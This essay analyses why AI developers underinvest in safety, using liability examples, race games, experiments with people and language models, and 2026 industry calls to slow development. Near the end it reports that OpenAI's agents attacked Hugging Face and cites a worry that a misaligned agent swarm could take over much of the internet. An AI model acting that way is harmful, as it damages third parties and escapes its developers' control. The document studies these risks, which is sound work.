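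Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one short exposure, not their later behavior. Still, if the effect is real, part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who can't rate the AI's response.

### Losses that customers never see

A company might fix one fault and ignore another that does just as much damage. Suppose, for example, a developer sells an AI agent with three faults, each of which will cause $10 million of losses unless the developer spends $4 million to fix it. The developer bears some of the loss through refunds, cancelled contracts and lawsuits.

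| Fault | Who loses | Total loss | Share that comes back | Developer's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files | Customers, who notice at once | $10 million | 60% | $6 million |
| The agent adds small errors to accounts | Customers, who blame their own staff | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| The agent writes code that lets hackers rob strangers | People who have never heard of the developer | $10 million | 5% | $0.5 million |

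A developer that cares only about profit fixes a fault if its own loss would exceed the $4 million cost of the fix, which here means if it bears more than 40 per cent of the damage. It will fix the first fault and leave the other two, even though fixing those would cost $8 million and prevent $20 million of losses. Liability law is meant to correct this by making the developer bear a larger share of the damage.

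In the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes a real case much like the third fault. AI coding tools can produce code with security flaws. These flaws harm the programmers somewhat, but they do the most harm to the people who later use the software, who may not know that an AI tool was involved. A court might well blame the programmer for failing to check the code. And if a million people lose a few dollars each, hardly any of them will find it worth suing.

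Buyers may be unable to judge how secure the code is, as with other software. Kolt adds that they may also never ask for a safer tool because they suspect no developer could supply one. AI systems that search code for flaws may since have made security easier to judge, but they don't give programmers much more reason to pay to protect strangers.

The gap is widest for rare disasters, which Kolt calls "algorithmic black swans". Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average loss is $1 billion a year, so society should pay $300 million a year for a safeguard that removes the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion, so its own average loss is at most $100 million a year, a third of what the safeguard costs.

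Customers could not easily correct this even if they cared, because a developer that skips the safeguard has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster. Throughout that time, its product would look as safe as a careful rival's and would probably be cheaper.

Kolt concludes that AI companies bear "only a fraction of the costs" of the harm they may cause and will invest too little in preventing it. They may still invest something. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began using filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Few customers would pay extra for such filters, which sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic (2026) says that its own safety framework pushed it to develop them and that some other companies have adopted similar ones.

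### The race to the top

When Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, it hoped to start a race to the top in which other developers would introduce similar policies. In Amodei's version, if one company can do well on safety and still compete, others will have reasons to copy it. Customer demand is only one of those reasons. Researchers may prefer to work for a careful company, and governments may turn its practices into rules.

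In 2026, Anthropic reviewed the results of its framework and found them mixed. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. Anthropic had also hoped that its framework would help create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, but this mostly didn't happen, partly because tests of dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results.

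Competition can push companies to be safer, as it did when OpenAI hurried to fix GPT-4o, but it can't ensure that every company is safe enough. When a disaster would harm everyone, the least careful developer matters at least as much as the most careful one. Meta did not publish a safety framework until February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and a former OpenAI safety researcher uses that delay to argue that nobody should rely on a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

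Meta may have published its framework for reasons other than competition. Along with 15 other developers, it had promised governments in Seoul that it would publish one by the next summit, in Paris, and it did so a few days before that deadline. The framework was also weak in places. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* points out that a model crosses some of Meta's danger thresholds only if it provides every capability an attack requires, so a model that helps with one important step might not cross them.

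A company that wants to win customers through safety has to talk about danger. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that such talk reassures engineers and business buyers but frightens the public. By the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their adverts, because these might remind people of crashes. A recent Anthropic television advert, which Altman said he had taken for satire, opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?"

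Gioino offers no sales figures to show that Anthropic's warnings have driven customers away. But if rivals believe, as General Motors did in 1956, that talk of safety puts customers off, they will be slower to compete on safety.

The cost of safeguards may limit the race more than the advertising does. Anthropic says it could afford its current protections on its own, but stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on how to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

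## Does competition make developers cut safety?

Developers have little commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on strangers. Dafoe argued that a race makes them neglect safety even when a disaster would harm them too, because a company that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Economists study such situations with games, in which each player chooses an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A very small game can show how Dafoe's argument works and when it fails.

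### A race between two firms

Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the prize evenly. If only one is fast, it takes 80 and the careful firm gets 20. Each fast firm adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing.

Two careful firms get 50 each. If only one firm is fast, it gets 80 and the careful firm gets 20, provided they avoid a disaster. The chance of that is 85 per cent, so the fast firm can expect 68 and the careful firm 17. If both are fast, the split is equal again, but the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 70 per cent, so each can expect 35.

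| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 17, B gets 68 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 68, B gets 17 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A firm does better by going fast whatever it expects its rival to do. It gets 68 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 17 if the rival is fast. So both go fast and get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective-action problem.

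The danger has to be very high before the firms slow down voluntarily. If each fast firm adds a risk *r* of disaster, a firm with a careful rival does better by going fast as long as 80(1 − *r*) is more than 50. With a fast rival, it does better by going fast as long as 50(1 − 2*r*) is more than 20(1 − *r*). Both conditions hold until *r* reaches 37.5 percentage points. At 37 points each, both firms would still go fast, although they would face a 74 per cent chance of disaster and could expect only 13 each.

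These sums leave out losses to anyone other than the firms. If the public would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, two fast firms that each added 15 percentage points to the risk would impose an expected loss of 300 on the public, and the firms' choices would stay the same.

A firm gains 18 by going fast, whatever its rival does. A promise to be careful therefore would not change either firm's choice, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by going fast. A fine of 20 for going fast would make both firms careful, so neither would pay it, and both would be better off than without it. Damages after a disaster would not work in this game, because the disaster leaves neither firm able to pay.

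The result also depends on how much of the prize a firm can win by going fast. If a fast firm won only 55 of the 100 against a careful rival, it could expect about 47, which is less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Both firms would then be careful without any fine. At 15 points of risk, a firm gains by going fast only if it would win at least 59. Dafoe's argument is therefore much stronger for a technology whose winner takes nearly everything than for one that leaves the runner-up a substantial share.

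*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing brings more risk and may bring less benefit than its advocates assume, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-firm game, enough extra risk or a small enough benefit would make care the better choice. The claim about opponents changes the game, because firm B's choice would then depend on firm A's. If B copied A, A would get 50 from care and 35 from racing, so it would be careful. Firms that choose only once cannot copy each other, but in models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can change speed over time and sometimes pause together.

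### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a better-known model. In it, more than two teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be.

Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution, for a safety level of 1, scores 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so the winner in this example has a 70 per cent chance of causing one.

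Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and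 in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain of ε*se*/µ equals the cost of ε/*n* when

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second-strongest team divided by *e*, so it is careful only when it is well ahead. With µ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

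| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both make disaster more likely. So does information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay in front.

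Adding teams doesn't always make disaster more likely. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. If the teams know one another's capabilities, however, the same increase in teams raises the chance from 10 to 22 per cent.

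In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now publish their models' test scores and can try one another's products, so they have a fairly good idea of who is ahead, at least among released models. Their situation is closer to the most dangerous column of the table. This isn't a reason to keep safety work secret, because the teams in the model learn about one another's capability but not about one another's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

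### The number of rivals

Each extra team in that model brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines an industry with a fixed total of resources that splits into more firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. With more firms, more of the industry's total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

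In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two companies are already racing, with a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which a third company would lose 200. If the third company stays out, its expected loss is 60. If it joins, the risk of disaster rises to 35 per cent and its expected loss from disaster rises to 70. But it also gains a one in three chance of a prize of 100 if there is no disaster, which is worth about 22. Its overall expected loss is then 48 instead of 60, so it joins,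 even though it would prefer that nobody had started the race.

This could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may also support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. In the model, a company can also slow the race without regulation if it convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, because its rivals should then slow down too. In the two-firm game they would not, because going fast is just as advantageous against a careful rival as against a fast one.

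In the model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the market is smaller than the critical size, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, but in a larger market the risk rises. Dziuda concludes that governments should not always restrict computing power, and might do better to limit the number of competitors and support the ones that remain. A government project that put safety first could also help by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

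A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that restraint's only drawback for a developer is a weaker competitive position, and that the risk depends only on the least careful developer. Any developer more careful than that one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the one that most wants to win. If a small technical lead is very likely to decide the contest, they take no precautions at all, even when each fears catastrophe far more than it values victory.

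In this model the danger is greatest with two developers, because with more, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins. Polborn notes that this holds only if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize were worth ten times as much as that loss, the model's formula gives a pressure to be reckless about 28 per cent higher with five developers than with two.

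The models therefore differ on whether a third or fourth developer makes a race more dangerous. In each, though, a developer with no rivals has less reason to cut safety than one with a rival.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of developers' hurry comes from competition itself and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. Dafoe and the reader had disagreed about much the same thing. In Gan's scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

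The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap between those two risks, and the shared danger accounts for the rest. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 44 per cent. Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on whether one removes the contest or the shared danger first.

These figures are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then made the contest just strong enough for racing developers to put half of their computing power into research, so its large role partly reflects that assumption. The shared danger in the model also threatens the other developers, not the public. Still, if the contest matters even roughly this much, making developers pay for the damage they do to others would leave much of the race in place, as Dafoe expected.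 Requiring developers to use more computing power for safety would not stop the race on its own either. When Gan raises every developer's share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Developers can cooperate and still compete, as long as each takes appropriate precautions. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of their paper, illustrates the conditions with examples, mostly from other industries. Four of the conditions correspond to payoffs in the two-firm game, and the fifth, trust, corresponds to what each firm expects the other to do.

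| Condition | In the two-firm game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to be careful | Developers disclose how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Two careful firms get more than 50 each | Companies meet to exchange ways of preventing fraud |
| Low exposure | A careful firm with a fast rival gets more than 17 | Makers of lead-free electronics lose little to a rival that still uses lead, because EU law keeps its products off the market |
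| Low advantage | A fast firm with a careful rival gets less than 68 | A USB connector that departs from the standard won't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Two fast firms get less than 35 each | The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 hurt the whole industry |

In the original game, a firm gains by going fast even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so trust alone cannot make it careful. Trust starts to matter once some of the payoffs change. Suppose a safety standard cuts the payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 68 to 45. A firm then does best by matching its rival, and will be careful only if it is more than 78 per cent sure that its rival will be too. If the standard also raised the payoff for being careful against a fast rival from 17 to 30, the firm would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure.

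Some of the examples rely on enforcement. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the EU. Companies mostly follow the USB standard without being forced to, because ignoring it makes their products worse. But if a developer skips a safety test, its AI model may work just as well for the customer.

The nuclear industry is a better example of voluntary action. After the Three Mile Island accident, it created and paid for a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. But American electricity companies were mostly local monopolies at the time and had little to gain by outpacing one another. They had also just seen one company's accident damage the reputation of them all. AI developers compete much more directly, and would need to cooperate before such an accident happens.

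Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. This helps only when the truth is more encouraging than what developers had believed. A developer that learns a rival is closer behind than it thought may cut safety further, as the leading team does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that collective-action problems of this kind generally arise where regulation is weak or absent. But it thought conventional regulation might work less well for AI, because the technology changes quickly and developers know far more about it than regulators do.

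### People in an AI race

Models show what players would do if they calculated their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward and an Unsafe move one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared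 them.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe. It was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe every time, and half that for a player who had done so half the time.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to be related to how often those people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

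The figure was higher, 64 per cent, in the group whose maximum risk was 10 per cent. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results. It also had more South Africans, about 69 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the group whose maximum risk was 60 per cent and 43 per cent in the group whose maximum was 90 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

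The prize may help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little, because it made a little unsafe play very tempting in all three groups. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win all 100 points. In the 90 per cent group, that move carried a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so a player who made it could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout and tying. In the 10 per cent group, the same move was worth about 109 points.

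Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in a version of the analysis that accounted for some pairs playing less safely than others overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

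The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the study's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead when both had chosen Safe in the previous round. This difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for players' first moves, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in one that didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations and don't show that one move caused the next.

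### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player game. Most were small, cheap models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the safer players, at 22 and 33 per cent.

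GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 per cent, but it played differently. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, but only two among Claude Opus 5's games.

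Some models responded more to the risk than people had. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose. An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts Unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90, but people's behaviour hardly changed between 60 and 90.

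A language model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. When tested for this, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, and may well have done better.

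The wording mattered too. Pham and colleagues told the story of the race in eight different ways and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with P and Q. The rules stayed the same, but the share of Unsafe moves changed by as much as 34 percentage points. Telling a model that it was playing a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised that share by 51 to 98 points. People might also be sensitive to wording, and the human participants saw their options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE in capital letters.

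Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. But adding players also changed the payoffs for each move, so the figures don't show the effect of competition alone and don't settle the economists' disagreement about numbers.

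### From players to companies

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have acted more safely without a rival. A better test would include some people who developed the technology alone and others whose rivals could win only a small part of the prize.

The game also differed from real AI development in who could be harmed. A reckless winner could lose only their own earnings, and nobody else could be harmed. In the kind of AI catastrophe that most worries people, a careful company could suffer for a reckless one's mistake. That might make companies more cautious than the participants, because they have more to lose, or less cautious, because their own care would not protect them from a rival's mistake.

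The participants played anonymously for a few pounds and could not talk to each other. An AI company has employees who may refuse to do something dangerous, investors who fear a scandal, and lawyers who know that a court may read the company's emails. It also makes decisions over months and can ask a rival or a government to agree to a common rule, but it has far more to gain by winning than the participants' £2.

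All of these games also assume that safety never helps a player win. That is wrong for the kinds of safety that customers pay for, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. The games apply best to the other kinds of safety, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

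*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading AI companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Unlike the experiments, these reports cover the companies and the kind of safety in question. But they don't show how long the same companies would have spent on testing without close competitors.

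## Can rivals slow down together without being forced?

The firms in the two-firm game choose only once, but real companies choose repeatedly, so they can slow down together, watch each other, and speed up again if one cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when this is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government intervention. Their paper appeared in September 2026, less than two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down.

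### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. During a pause, this danger continues until the threshold reaches the leader's capability, because the leader's existing models are still in use.

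A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. If both firms move at full speed, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both move only as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year and they face no danger. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that α − β is 0.10, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15. The two firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard λ, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is the same however far above the threshold they go. Measured in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, pacing forever is worth

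1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10,

and racing forever is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

Both firms prefer to race when the hazard is below 5 per cent a year and to pace when it is above that. Racing is worth 12.5 at a hazard of 3 per cent but only 7.7 at 8 per cent, and it is worth the same as pacing at 5 per cent.

The firms may end up racing even if both would prefer pacing. A firm that slows from full speed to the threshold's speed gives up 1 − *g* units of capability a year. If its rival slows too, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because it loses α for each unit it gives up but regains β for each unit its rival gives up. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. These two reductions are the model's cutoffs. The lower one is 5 per cent in the example. The upper one depends on α itself, not only on α − β, and is 10 per cent if α is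 0.20 and β is 0.10.

| Hazard a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either one could do better by racing, whatever the other did. Above the upper cutoff, they cannot sustain permanent racing, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

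Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If each expects the other to pace, but to race forever after any breach, both pace. Both race if each expects the other to race, even though both would be better off pacing. Trust and public promises can therefore change the outcome in this range, which they could not do in the two-firm game.

The range is wider when the firms gain more at each other's expense. With α at 0.30 and β at 0.20, the firms' joint growth is the same as before, but racing remains a stable outcome until the hazard passes 15 per cent.

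Firms that have already gone far past the threshold may not pause, because they would give up growth and still risk disaster while they wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 8 per cent, two firms in the example that are level with each other will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing is worth 14.3 instead of 10, and the firms can keep pacing even at a hazard of 3 per cent. A government could therefore encourage restraint by paying for safety research, without restricting anyone's speed.

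The model includes only the two firms' losses. At a hazard of 3 per cent a year, they race despite a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Racing gains each firm 2.5 years' worth of current profits, or 5 years' worth between them. If a disaster would also cost outsiders more than 30 times one firm's annual profit, the expected cost to outsiders, discounted at the same rate, exceeds the firms' combined gain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they bore any of these losses. Otherwise, firms hold back voluntarily only when the danger is bad for business, and the public might want them to do so much earlier.

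### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version of their model in which a fixed delay passes before a firm's capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to earn money and create danger. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead. The rival starts racing when it finds out but never closes the gap.

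The longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing varies widely. With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, it is about 8 years at a hazard of 8 per cent, 2 years at 6 per cent and 1 year at 5.5 per cent. With α at 0.50 and β at 0.40, it is only about 17 months at 8 per cent, because a secret lead then takes much more from the rival. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, and below the lower cutoff they cannot sustain it at all.

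Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns it is behind can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to detect a rival that breaks a slowdown. Openness is therefore more likely to help rivals that are already trying to slow down together than rivals that are racing.

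### How much a developer gains by not waiting

Gan is more pessimistic about promises to slow down. The developers in Gan's model choose only once how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. Each developer asks whether one more month of delay would make the world safer by enough to outweigh the downside. That downside has three parts, measured here in percentage points of cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period.

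| Reason not to wait a month | If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe | If it carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The developer counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delay worsens its odds of winning the prize | 7.5 | about 1 |
| Total | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Under a common rule, the three developers would face only the 0.25, because delaying all of them equally would not change who wins. They would accept many delays that a racing developer would refuse. But any one of them could gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge to keep to the common speed would not hold in this model.

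The 7.5 figure depends on Gan's assumption that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. That share would fall to 0.33 per cent if speed did not affect who wins, and to 3.1 per cent if each developer counted all the danger it added, which shows that the pressures reinforce each other.

Restraint by one developer still lowers the risk. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A common rule that delayed the most capable AI by no more than a year would lower the chance more, to 47 per cent.

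Gan finds that the race would also slow if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead by hurrying. But real developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published, which the model leaves out.

Because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a breach and respond to it, they can keep a promise that Gan's firms cannot. Whether real developers can slow down together therefore depends partly on how quickly they would notice that a rival had sped up.

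### What people in the industry asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be good to slow AI development if that were possible, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). But it warned that a slowdown might only let "the least cautious actors catch up". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow development when necessary.

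In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. By mid-September, the statement had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and, as Willison noted, Amodei.

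The statement was a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry's view was that no company could risk slowing down alone.

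The US government had already slowed some companies down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement and said that developers must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

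He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' support.
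- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that each side complies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. This resembles the remedy Fudenberg and Koh propose for hidden models. But if evaluators only checked that a company keeps its safety promises, rivals would not learn how capable its next model is. For that, the evaluators would also have to publish the company's rate of progress.

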